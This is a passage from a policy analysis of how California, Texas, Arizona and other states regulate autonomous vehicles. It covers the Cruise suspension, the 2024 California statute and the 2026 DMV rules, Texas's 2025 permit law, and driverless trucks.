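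When Buckley and colleagues interviewed state officials, Virginia was among the states that wanted to collect disengagement figures. The weaknesses of those figures had been public for years, and California would soon abandon them, so these states seem to have been copying California more than learning from its experience. Pennsylvania collects data on miles driven, traffic conditions and violations by vehicle operators. Tracking violations fits the concern about safety drivers that shaped the state's guidance after the Tempe crash.

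Arizona still has no reporting law, but its transportation department keeps an informal log of AV crashes. It asks companies to tell it about crashes they must report to NHTSA and anything else likely to attract public attention, then checks the log against the federal data every month. The department has no record of the miles AVs drive in the state. To the extent that Arizona relies on another government's reporting system, it uses the federal one rather than California's.

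Researchers made more use of California's reports. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used the state's disengagement reports to study the limits of automated driving. The study was the first part of a larger effort to define the crash problems of automated vehicles.

California and the companies it regulated paid to produce this evidence, and anyone could read it for free. But there is little sign that other states used it to write their rules. One reason is that it showed how particular companies' cars were performing, but little about whether California's permits made testing safer. To learn that, another government would have needed similar records from a state without such permits. At the start of 2020, Waymo was testing in California while running a ride service for about 1,500 paying users in suburban Phoenix,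 usually with safety drivers in the cars. If Arizona had asked for the same reports, the two states could have compared one company's driving under two very different sets of rules.

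## Cruise's suspension and the rules California rewrote

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise never returned to driverless service. California then rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules. The DMV had to publish its reasons for each change, so readers can check which new rules respond to something that went wrong on the road.

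### What Cruise left out

Cruise was on bad terms with San Francisco before the crash. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city had asked the commission to make AVs meet safety requirements before letting them expand, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

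In the October crash, a human driver hit the woman as she was crossing at Fifth and Market streets, threw her in front of the Cruise car and fled, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It detected a collision and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, reaching 7 miles per hour, Bloomberg News reported. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible because it clears the road, but here it may have worsened her injuries.

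Cruise met the DMV the next day and showed it video from the car's cameras. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. The DMV then asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shared the material proactively and swiftly. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired reported that staff had tried to play the full video for regulators, that poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging.

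On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial deployment and for testing without a driver. The company could still test with safety drivers. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gives two of the grounds, that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the order, reproduced in a CPUC document, the omission made it harder for the department to evaluate the cars in time.

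That complaint exposed a weakness in California's rules as well as in Cruise's conduct. California did not require crash reports under a deployment permit, so the DMV depended heavily on what Cruise chose to tell it in a meeting. The federal crash-reporting order did apply, and a federal agency supplied the missing fact.

The fines came later and totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. In June 2024 the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500. That September the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports had omitted the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.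 Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines, because it set the company back a year while Waymo kept growing.

### Texas and Arizona did not have to act

Cruise was also running driverless cars in Austin, Houston and Phoenix. Texas had no AV permit to suspend in 2023, and a 2017 state law barred its cities from regulating AVs. Arizona had no application process either, but it had shown after the Tempe crash that it could stop a company.

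*Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports that Cruise halted its robotaxis across the country within days of California's order. Texas had not ordered the company to stop, so people in Austin and Houston benefited from California's permit system, which Texas had not paid to run. This resembles free riding, although there is no evidence that Texas was counting on California.

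Luck also played a part. Cruise could lawfully have kept driving in Texas, much as Uber had turned to Arizona in 2016. A company with less to lose, or one that did not operate in California, might have kept driving there. When Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers in 2024, it started in Phoenix, which could be forum shopping, though it did the same in California later that year.

### The 2024 statute

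California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1777 in September 2024 to address two problems that driverless cars had created for cities. Its main provisions took effect on July 1, 2026.

One problem was that police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Under the statute, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV later cut this to 24 hours when the officer believes the car put others in danger. The notice does not impose a fine, though news reports often call it a ticket. Instead, the DMV can investigate and then restrict or suspend the company's permit.

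Phil Koopman, an AV safety expert, argued that the lack of a fine matters little because a few hundred dollars means nothing to a large company, and that how officials use the information is what matters (Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*). The Cruise penalties support this view.

Rodriguez also describes the best-known example of the problem. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket. The governor had signed the law a year earlier, so the incident could not have prompted it. It happened during the 21 months that California gave companies and police to prepare.

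The other problem was that driverless cars were obstructing emergency crews. The San Francisco Fire Department had been recording such incidents since 2022. The statute requires a phone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link in the car. Company staff must answer either one within 30 seconds and be able to immobilize the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message" marking out an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly.

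### The rules of April 2026

The DMV published its first draft of new rules in April 2025 and revised it twice. Carmakers, technology companies, consumer and privacy advocates, and local transportation agencies attended a hearing in San Francisco that June, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The final rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, are more than a hundred pages long and come with a 278-page explanation, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV summarizes them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table lists the main requirements for light vehicles and the reasons the department gave in its two statements.

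| Rule | What it requires | Reason the DMV gave |
|---|---|---|
| Staged testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without one, before driverless commercial service; 10,000 at each stage for low-speed vehicles | Mileage of companies it had already approved |
| Safety case | A full description of the company's argument and evidence that its system is safe enough | Industry best practice |
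| Notices of noncompliance | Company reports each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | 2024 statute |
| Emergency contact | Staff answer first responders within 30 seconds | 2024 statute |
| Emergency geofencing | Company directs its cars out of the area within two minutes | 2024 statute |
| First responder plans | Published instructions for approaching, disabling and moving the car, updated every year | Meetings with first responders; industry guidance |
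| Remote staff | Training for all; a state permit for remote drivers and a driver's license for remote assistants | Growing reliance on remote staff; DMV experience; industry practice |
| Immobilization reports | Company reports stops in a traffic lane when someone has to retrieve or drive the car | Stalled cars in 2021 and 2022; NHTSA's investigation of Cruise |
| System-failure reports | Company reports malfunctions that make a safety driver take over | Companies' objections to disengagement reports |
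| Hard-braking reports | Company reports sudden braking above a threshold | Academic and insurance research |
| Crash and mileage reports | Companies in commercial service report crashes, as testers already did, and miles driven | Transparency; consistency with federal reports |
| Permit restrictions | DMV can limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it drives in | Its old powers allowed only a complete stop |

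Of the new rules, the requirement that companies report immobilized cars has the clearest origin in a failure. The California DMV cited the stalled cars it had been hearing about and an investigation of Cruise over such stops, which NHTSA had opened in December 2022, ten months before the October crash. This is regulatory learning in the strict sense, though the DMV learned from the stalled cars rather than from the crash.

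For the rules that came from the statute, the DMV mostly copied the legislature's provisions into its regulations. It did more work on the first responder plans. California had required a plan for police since 2018, and the DMV extended it to fire and medical crews after holding roundtables with first responders. Companies must now explain, for example, where rescuers can safely cut into a car and how to move it if nobody answers the phone.

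### Rules that fit the October crash

Several other changes closely match problems from the October crash, although the DMV explained them in general terms. Companies in commercial service must now report crashes to the department. In its first draft, the department proposed a 24-hour deadline for reporting crashes that injure or kill someone, which would apply if the federal reporting order lapsed. It also proposed allowing suspension of a deployment permit for misleading information in any submission, not just a permit application. A new "preliminary information notice" lets the department demand details of a serious incident, including video, within 72 hours or sometimes 24. Under either deadline, the DMV could have required the full Cruise video well before October 13.

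The rules require a car to keep at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, as an older statute already did. That requirement doesn't cover the crucial evidence in Cruise's case, which came after the collision. The DMV can still ask for later footage, but its staff must first realize they need it.

When the DMV wanted Cruise to run fewer cars in August 2023, it had to rely on the company's agreement. It can now restrict a permit by ordering a smaller fleet or requiring a safety driver, without shutting down the whole service. A regulator may be quicker to use a limited sanction than one that could destroy a company, but it may also settle for restrictions when it should suspend the permit.

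None of the rules listed here specifies what a car must do after it hits someone. Cruise changed how its own cars respond in November 2023, when it recalled 950 of them to update the software. The DMV's closest requirement is the safety case, in which a company must describe how it helps people after a crash and how it passes on information about the incident. The department took these topics from an industry consortium's guidance, so the match with Cruise's failures may be a coincidence.

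### Rules without an incident behind them

The mileage minimum is the weakest of the new rules as a safety test. The DMV based the 50,000-mile figure on data from companies it had approved for driverless testing. One of them, Cruise, drove more than 800,000 miles in automated mode in California in 2019 alone, so the rule would not have delayed it. Driving 100,000 miles also can't reveal much about the risk of deaths, since even the 2.9 million miles that all the companies together drove in 2019 were too few.

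The department says it will judge each application as a whole, and it does not treat the minimum test mileage as proof of safety. The rule may still keep out companies with almost no experience. Sidley notes that California is the only state to require a set number of test miles, so researchers could now compare it with other states.

The safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Covington (2026), another law firm, counts 14 areas that it must cover, and notes that NHTSA has only encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. The DMV will evaluate the safety cases it receives and may bring in outside experts. This is close to what the NTSB asked Arizona to do after the death in Tempe, but the DMV attributed the contents of the safety case to industry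 practice.

The usefulness of the safety case will depend on the DMV's reviewers. The regulations allow deployment only if the DMV is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk," a term that Covington notes they do not define. The DMV also agreed to accept a description of how the evidence supports the company's case instead of all the evidence, which can be long and highly technical. Reviewers can ask for more, but they may approve a well-written summary if they are overworked.

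For hard braking, the DMV relied on research about human drivers. Its first draft counted braking that exceeded half the force of gravity and slowed the car by 7 miles per hour within a second. Several studies had linked braking of about this strength to risky driving. The link is less clear for AVs. A human who brakes hard has often noticed a danger late, but an AV may also brake hard because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle or reacted correctly to a child running into the road. The draft asked companies what had triggered each event, which would help distinguish these cases.

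The system-failure reports, a measure companies had proposed themselves, replace disengagement reports. They leave out precautionary takeovers, which should remove the penalty for having careful safety drivers. But a company must still decide whether a takeover followed a malfunction or was only a precaution, and it has an incentive to report fewer malfunctions.

The DMV proposed permits and training for remote staff in April 2025, before a US Senate hearing in early 2026 revealed that people outside the country were helping to guide robotaxis. Sidley suggests that the rules for remote staff respond in part to that hearing. The hearing did not produce the rules, though it may have made them easier to defend.

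### What San Francisco lost in the revisions

In its comments on the first draft, San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, supported individual permits for both remote drivers, who can steer and brake a car from a distance, and remote assistants, who only advise it. The final rules require permits only for remote drivers.

The city also lost a dispute over what the car's indicator light must show. The first draft required an indicator that first responders could understand, showing whether the car was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped. The revised draft required only a light inside the cabin to show that the system was on. SFMTA objected that the DMV had "accepted industry arguments" and that the law did not require the change. Firefighters approaching a stopped car have good reason to want to know whether it is about to move. However, Covington warns that state rules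 on equipment may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design.

The geofencing rule became weaker too, though less visibly. Under the first draft, cars had to stay out of a closed area until the agency that closed it reopened it. Under the final version, which follows the statute, a closure ends after the period an official specifies unless the official extends it, so an incident commander at a long fire has to remember to renew the order. The two-minute limit also applies to the company's instruction to its cars, and a car stalled inside the area may be unable to carry it out.

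The DMV also dropped its proposal for annual permit renewals and kept the existing two-year term. These concessions do not amount to a race to the bottom, because the department was responding to companies that already operated in California, and the final rules are still much stricter than the ones they replaced.

### Power cuts and traffic jams

San Francisco had new complaints after December 20, 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals across much of the city and Waymo cars stalled at intersections. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that there were so many requests at once that replies were delayed.

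The DMV's draft already partly addressed this weakness by requiring companies to explain how they decide how many remote assistants to have available, though it did not set a minimum. But the reporting rule may not cover such an event. A car that waits in the road for an assistant's reply and then drives on would probably not count as immobilized, because nobody has to retrieve or drive it. A hundred cars could each block an intersection for several minutes without appearing in the reports.

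The outage came two days after the comment period on the first revision closed and a month before the DMV published the second revision. So the DMV had time to respond, but reopening a major part of the rules would have delayed all of them.

Traffic jams followed on July 4, 2026. Later that month Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city, backed a bill in Congress to control AVs, especially around first responders (DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). The city's transit and public safety officials supported it too.

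The jams came too soon to judge California's new rules. The statute's main provisions had been in force for only three days, and a company has 30 business days to set up geofencing with an agency that asks for it. But geofencing will not solve the whole problem, because the statute defines an emergency as an unexpected occurrence, and holiday crowds are predictable. San Francisco still cannot limit the number of robotaxis on a busy night, though it can ask the DMV, which now has the power to do so.

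### Whether California needed the other states

California learned from its own experience. It allowed driverless service without requiring reports of stalled cars, then found that it needed them and changed the rule. In explaining its rules for light vehicles, the state referred to its own permit holders, meetings with first responders, federal investigators, industry guidance and published research, but did not rely on how another state's rules had worked. Boehmke and Witmer similarly found that states stopped learning from others about casino agreements once they had experience of their own.

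This suggests that a single national regulator could have learned the same lessons, perhaps sooner. NHTSA was investigating Cruise's stalled cars more than three years before California adopted its reporting rule. If NHTSA had run a permit system, it could also have suspended Cruise nationwide, without depending on the company to stop in Texas.

But there is a good argument that letting states differ protected against a bad national rule. Congress had not created a national permit system, and if it had passed a law in 2017, it might well have chosen something closer to Texas's rules. No agency would then have had a permit to suspend in October 2023. Because states could differ, California had built a system that worked when it was needed. This benefit is different from the one claimed in the laboratory argument.

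In the autumn of 2023, Cruise was running the same kind of car in California, Arizona and Texas under three different sets of rules. Comparing the three states might have shown whether California's permits made the company more careful or only made it easier to punish. But the states had no matching records of crashes, stalled cars and miles driven, so they missed the chance to compare their rules, as they had with Waymo a few years earlier. California now has good evidence about what its old rules failed to catch, but much less about whether they prevented any harm.

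## Texas's light rules, driverless trucks and the 2025 permit law

When California suspended Cruise in 2023, Texas had no permit it could have revoked. Its legislature created one in 2025. Texas is the best place to look for a race to the bottom, because it had some of the lightest rules in the country and had attracted a good share of the industry. A state afraid of losing companies would be expected to leave those rules alone. Driverless trucks are a second test, because California kept them off its roads until 2026 while the companies that make them expanded in Texas.

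### Five conditions and no application

Texas's 2017 statute, Senate Bill 2205, let a vehicle drive itself on the state's highways, with or without a person inside, if it met five conditions. According to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017), the vehicle had to be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law and safety standards, be registered and titled in Texas, and have the insurance an ordinary car needs. Companies did not have to apply for permission or notify the state before operating. The law also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules, so the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) could not have created a permit system like California's.

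General Motors and Waymo testified for the bill, nobody testified against it, and the Senate passed it 31 to 0. Supporters argued that companies needed to know their obligations before testing in Texas, and that driverless cars had so far proved safer than human drivers. Some opponents thought any statute might hold back a technology whose development nobody could yet foresee, and preferred to let the market regulate itself. Others wanted higher insurance limits because small firms might fit ordinary cars with driving systems and be unable to pay for the damage they caused.

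It is hard to call this a step in a race to the bottom, because Texas had no AV rules to weaken. Government Technology's *Texas Senate Unanimously Approves Bill to Create Self Driving Vehicle Standards* described it as the state's first regulation of the technology. The legislature did give up power that Texas might later want, as a state might do to attract companies. But in the House Research Organization's summary, supporters cited certainty and safety and did not mention any other state, so Texas may have wanted light rules for its own reasons.

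### A permit law inside a trucking bill

In March 2025, Senator Robert Nichols filed Senate Bill 2425, which would have required companies to get state authorization before operating vehicles without a driver. The Senate passed it in April. It reached the House calendar on May 26 but went no further, according to LegiScan's *TX SB2425* (2025). The House preserved its contents by adding nearly the same text to another bill, SB 2807, on third reading, the last stage before a final vote, in an amendment that the Texas Legislature published.

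SB 2807 was originally about independent contractors in trucking. Trucking companies worried that if they required these contractors to use safety equipment, a court might treat them as employees. In the statement of purpose in the Senate Research Center's *BILL ANALYSIS* (2025) of the final law, the sponsor still discusses only that problem, describes the bill as "narrow, targeted legislation" and never mentions driverless vehicles. The Texas Legislature's *WITNESS LIST* (2025) shows that the bill's supporters at its Senate hearing on April 23 came from trucking companies, their trade association and a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits. AV permits were not yet in the bill, so these supporters had no reason to discuss them.

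The reasons for the permit therefore have to come from the record of Nichols's bill, which contains little explanation. According to the Senate Research Center's *BILL ANALYSIS* (2025) of the version he filed, Nichols wanted companies to give TxDMV information before operating, file a plan for emergency crews with the state's Department of Public Safety, and face suspension in some circumstances. In the House, the sponsor told a committee that "issues in the governance of AVs still persist," according to the Texas Legislature's *BILL ANALYSIS*. Neither explanation of the bill's purpose named a crash, a company or a city.

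Some legislators probably had Cruise in mind, since a state that had watched San Francisco in 2023 would want a plan for emergency crews and the power to suspend permits. But Texas left no record like Pennsylvania's, where task force members told federal investigators that the Tempe crash had influenced them. Many of the written assurances Texas now requires also resemble those Arizona adopted in 2018, so Texas may have copied Arizona's requirements without studying how they had worked. The law is consistent with Texas having learned from other states' experience, but the published reasons for it don't establish that.

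The companies' position is better documented. At the hearing on April 2, 2025, General Motors testified in favor of Nichols's bill, and Waymo, the truck developer Kodiak, the state's trucking association, two road-safety groups and the City of Houston registered their support. Tesla and the AV industry's trade association testified without taking a side. The Texas Legislature's *WITNESS LIST* (2025) shows that the only witness against the bill led a group that campaigns against toll roads.

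An established company has good reasons to welcome a modest permit. It gets a clear statement that the law does not require a licensed driver, and the state gets a way to remove a careless competitor whose crash could turn the public against the whole industry. The industry also faced a worse alternative that spring, House Bill 4402, which would have required trained human operators in AVs. The bill cleared the House transportation committee as Aurora, another truck developer, was removing its safety drivers. The Teamsters (2025) urged legislators to pass it, but it did not become law.

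Several of the companies had asked for the 2025 law, so it is weaker evidence against a race between states than it first appears. States in a race avoid rules that drive companies away, and these companies wanted this one. The law shows that a state with a large industry can add rules, but not that Texas was willing to add rules the industry opposed.

### How the authorization works

A company applying to TxDMV gives its contact details and describes its vehicles. It or the manufacturer states in writing that the vehicles can obey traffic law, stop safely if the driving system fails, and meet the conditions on recording devices, federal standards, registration and insurance. The company also certifies that the Department of Public Safety has its plan for emergency crews, which must explain how to reach a fleet specialist, how to tell whether the system is driving, and how to move and tow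 the vehicle. TxDMV must approve a complete application, and the authorization does not expire.

Unlike California, Texas does not require test miles or a safety case, and TxDMV staff do not have to judge whether the software drives well. The two Senate Research Center analyses show that the bill became more favorable to companies between March and its passage.

| | Nichols's bill as filed | Law as enacted |
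|---|---|---|
| Who needs authorization | Anyone running an AV on public roads without a human driver | Only those carrying goods or passengers commercially |
| Operating without it | Each day and each vehicle is a separate offense | Each day is a separate offense |
| When operation "endangers the public" | Not defined | When it has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury |
| Company says it has fixed a problem | TxDMV can act if it finds the statement inaccurate | The law omits this wording |
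| Hearing for a suspended company | TxDMV sets one within 5 days of a request | Within 60 days of the final decision, or the suspension ends automatically |

A suspension for unsafe driving takes several steps. TxDMV must first decide that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public. It then sends the company a notice with its evidence and allows a "reasonable period" to correct the problem. If the company does not, TxDMV issues a decision, and the company has 10 days to ask for a review. TxDMV has up to 10 more days to complete the review, and the suspension takes effect only after that. TxDMV can suspend a company immediately for failing to keep its paperwork current, but must lift that suspension when the documents arrive.

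Texas now has a permit it could suspend in a case like Cruise's, but it would first have to give the company time to fix the problem. California suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving the full video. California's other ground, that Cruise had misrepresented its cars' safety, has no clear counterpart in the Texas statute. A stalled robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for five minutes may be a serious nuisance, but TxDMV could not use this power unless the car was also likely to injure someone badly.

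The law took effect on September 1, 2025, according to the Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program*, but TxDMV and the Department of Public Safety first had to write the rules for applying. The authorization requirement did not apply in practice until the spring of 2026. On May 11, 2026, TxDMV issued a sheet for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation*, listing what commercial operators must have. According to its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page, TxDMV can restrict or revoke an authorization, while state and local police enforce traffic law. Under the new law, officers can ticket the company.

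### Austin between the two laws

Most of Austin's experience with robotaxis came before Texas began enforcing the permit requirement. Waymo began carrying passengers there through Uber's app in March 2025. Tesla followed on June 22 with a small fleet of its own cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. A group of Democratic legislators had asked Tesla to wait until the permit law took effect in September, but it launched under the old law. The legislature had already passed the permit law, so Tesla's driving in Austin cannot have prompted it.

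The clearest safety problem involved school buses. Drivers must stop when a bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. By December 2025, the Austin school district had counted about 20 times that school year when a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus, some of them after the company had updated its software to prevent it. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were traveling to and from school. Waymo refused, and the district had no power to make it comply. NHTSA was already investigating when Waymo issued a recall that month to change the software.

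This evidence came from cameras that the district had on its buses to catch human drivers, and that also caught Waymo's cars, not from any AV law. San Francisco's fire department had also kept its own log of incidents when neither state agency was collecting one. In both cities, a local body with no authority over AVs found a failure that the state had not asked companies to report.

It is unclear how Texas would use its new power in a case like this. Passing a stopped bus could easily lead to serious injury, so TxDMV might be able to act. But it would begin by giving Waymo notice and time to fix the problem, and Waymo was already working on a fix. The state could have added pressure and perhaps restricted Waymo's driving during school hours, which is roughly what the district wanted.

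Tesla's Cybercab has two doors and no steering wheel or pedals. Texas requires ride-service vehicles to have four doors, but the 2025 law exempted driverless cars from that rule, which removed one state obstacle to the Cybercab. The design must still satisfy federal law, and Texas relies on a written statement that it does. When the Cybercab came under federal inquiry in September 2026, Texas had no technical review of its own to compare with the federal one.

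### California's ban and the trucks in Texas

California banned AVs over 10,000 pounds, including all large freight trucks, from its public roads. It was the only state to do so, partly because unions had long objected that driverless trucks would eliminate jobs, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. Companies had to test heavy trucks elsewhere. Kodiak had an office in Mountain View, California, but its representative who supported Nichols's bill gave an address in Lancaster, Texas.

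California's legislature wanted protection that would outlast the DMV's ban, so in 2023 and 2024 it passed bills requiring a trained person in heavy AVs. Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2024) reported that the industry's opposition had not persuaded legislators at a hearing that June. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, as CCJ's *Texas proposes driverless truck ban as Uber Freight, Hirschbach partnership takes off* noted in covering a similar Texas bill. He called the 2023 bill unnecessary because the DMV already had the authority to regulate the trucks.

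Aurora started commercial service in Texas without safety drivers in April 2025. It had driven just over 1,200 miles that way when CCJ reported the launch. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, told a California Assembly hearing that the total had passed 370,000 miles by June 2026, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026).

The California DMV lifted the ban on April 28, 2026. Before offering driverless commercial service, a company must now test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, ten times the requirement for ordinary cars. The trucks may not carry hazardous materials or oversized loads. Aurora's total mileage since its Texas launch is less than one phase requires, and at its average pace since then, a phase would take about a year and a half.

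Half a million miles, like the test mileage for cars, is too little to measure the risk of deaths. It might reveal more common problems, such as trucks that stop in a traffic lane. Scott Moura, a Berkeley engineering professor, told the hearing that stopping in a lane is much more dangerous on a highway than on a city street, because there isn't always a shoulder to pull onto.

Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August 2026. Kodiak had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its Mountain View office (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Both companies must keep a safety driver at the wheel and may not test on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between destinations. Kodiak's chief executive called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves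 Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

On August 5, days before the permits, Teamsters California (2026) sued the DMV to overturn the rules. The union's main argument is procedural. A California agency must prepare a detailed economic assessment if a rule's costs or benefits will exceed $50 million in the first year. Matt Broad, who represents the union, told the June hearing that the DMV had avoided the assessment by claiming driverless trucks would cost no California jobs. He called that "not a serious position." The union also argues that the DMV failed to weigh the danger to other people on the road. A court could accept either argument without deciding whether the trucks are safe.

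### What California took from Texas

California could not have based its decision to allow driverless trucks on their performance in Texas. The DMV published draft rules that included trucks in April 2025, the same month that Aurora began running without safety drivers. Urmson recalled that the department began considering trucks about five years before the hearing. Driverless trucks had been running in Texas for a year by the time California adopted the final rules, so the DMV could have used that experience to decide the details.

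The department's testimony shows little sign of that. Its two officials gave the Assembly committee a full account of the new rules in June 2026 and did not mention Texas in their opening remarks. Moura did, calling Texas the strongest of five states where such trucks already operate. But he added that those states were "generating operational experience" while California was "generating regulatory experience." He also warned that California's trucks would face different conditions, because they would pass through dense urban corridors such as the route inland from the Los Angeles ports.

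One exchange suggests that California officials had not borrowed much practical knowledge from other states either. Tye Meeks of the California Highway Patrol said its weigh stations could handle autonomous trucks with test drivers, but were "not currently prepared for full autonomy mode." The patrol still had to work out where driverless trucks would pull over and how officers would inspect them. Texas had already faced the same problem, because Aurora's trucks had by then been running there without safety drivers for more than a year.

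California does accept test miles driven in Texas as evidence about a company's trucks, but it has not asked whether Texas's rules made those trucks safer. Broad complained of a loophole that lets companies do the "vast majority of their testing miles in Arizona or Texas" and then deploy in California's fog, wildfire smoke and mountain passes. The practice can also be seen as a sensible way to avoid duplicate tests, since a truck's safe driving near Dallas is some evidence of how it will drive near Fresno.

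Aurora also told the committee that it had simulated 24 fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on Interstate 45 in Texas between 2018 and 2022, with its own system driving the vehicle that had caused each crash. Urmson said the system avoided all of them, and that a similar study of Interstate 5 near Sacramento had the same result. These results show that the system does not repeat certain human mistakes in simulation, but not how often it would make its own mistakes on trips that a human driver would have finished safely. Urmson acknowledged that "we don't yet have the statistical evidence."

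There is more evidence of a fear of losing business, though it isn't conclusive. The DMV had said as early as 2019 that its rules were pushing truck developers into other states. When it lifted the ban in 2026, its director, Steve Gordon, said the new rules would support the industry's growth while improving safety and accountability. Lori Wilson, who chaired the June hearing, asked whether the rules also offered "a path forward for the driverless innovation being developed right here in California." Urmson found some of them onerous, but said they gave Aurora the certainty to "continue to build and invest in California."

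These remarks show that officials cared about keeping an industry, and competition probably made California's ban harder to defend. But the DMV may have intended to lift the ban regardless of what Texas did. In 2019 it had postponed heavy trucks rather than ruling them out, and by 2026 it had regulated driverless cars for eight years.

### Whether the order of events fits a race

The sequence of rules in Texas and California does not look like a race to the bottom. Under Konisky's test, each state in such a race would follow the other's looser rules more readily than its stricter ones.

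| Date | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Allows driverless vehicles without a permit; bars city and agency rules | Keeps test permits; bars AVs over 10,000 pounds |
| 2019 | | DMV proposes tests of light delivery vehicles |
| 2023–2024 | | Newsom vetoes two bills requiring people in heavy AVs |
| April 2025 | Senate passes permit bill; Aurora drops its safety drivers | DMV publishes draft rules admitting heavy trucks |
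| June 2025 | Permit bill becomes law | |
| April 2026 | | DMV lifts the truck ban and tightens its rules for cars |
| Spring 2026 | Permit requirement reaches the road | |
| August 2026 | | First heavy-truck permits; Teamsters sue |

Texas tightened its rules while California, its main rival, was preparing to admit driverless trucks. A state racing to have the lightest rules should have been most reluctant to tighten them then. California loosened its rules for trucks but remained much stricter than Texas, and it tightened its rules for cars at the same time. The two states became more alike, which can happen without a race to loosen rules.

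Taken alone, California's decision on trucks comes closest to a state loosening its rules under competitive pressure. California had been strict, but it relaxed its ban after companies had gone elsewhere, and its regulator had cited their departure. Whether the new rules are looser than California would have chosen without competition depends on whose preference counts as the state's. The legislature voted twice to require a human driver, the governor vetoed both bills, and the DMV then wrote rules closer to the governor's view. Competition with Texas may have strengthened the governor's position, but the disagreement within California could have produced the same result without it.

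Competition might also discourage states from tightening their rules, which would be harder to see in a list of laws. California's vetoes and the changes that softened Nichols's bill before it passed could be examples. Proving it would take evidence that Newsom or the Texas House acted because companies might leave. Newsom said he issued the first veto because the DMV already had enough authority, and the Texas bill analyses contain no explanation for the changes.

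Texas's legislature has ordered a study of how AVs have been deployed under the 2025 law. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, supports the study but thinks the state should collect more data before judging the program. The Texas statute makes that difficult because it does not require companies to report mileage or stalled vehicles. California will get this data from Aurora and Kodiak in monthly reports during testing. Both companies also drive on Texas highways, so Texas could learn a good deal from the reports if California publishes them. At the June hearing, Broad and a lawyer for injured people objected that the new rules do not guarantee public access to the reports, and Wilson promised to ask the DMV whether it would release the data.

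## Model laws, agency guidance and Congress as carriers of lessons

A state's lessons about driverless vehicles can reach other governments by several routes. Lawyers can write them into a model statute, motor vehicle officials can put them in guidelines, and a government drafting its first rules can send researchers to ask the state about them. Congress or NHTSA can turn a state's rule into a national one. So far these routes have spread definitions and administrative advice, but little evidence about which rules work.

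### Federal advice to the states

NHTSA made the first attempt at a template for states with the "Model State Policy" in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016. It advised each state to name a lead agency, set up a committee of the departments involved and have companies apply before testing. A year later, NHTSA replaced the policy with guidance that, according to Low (2018), set out federal and state roles and offered best practices for legislatures and highway safety officials. NHTSA had little experience to draw on for either document. California had been issuing test permits for only two years when the first one appeared.

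Some states did use federal advice. Buckley and colleagues report that Maryland adopted it for its permit process. But the Eno Center for Transportation notes that NHTSA last updated its technical guidance in 2017. The guidance therefore predates both the death in Tempe and Cruise's crash in San Francisco.

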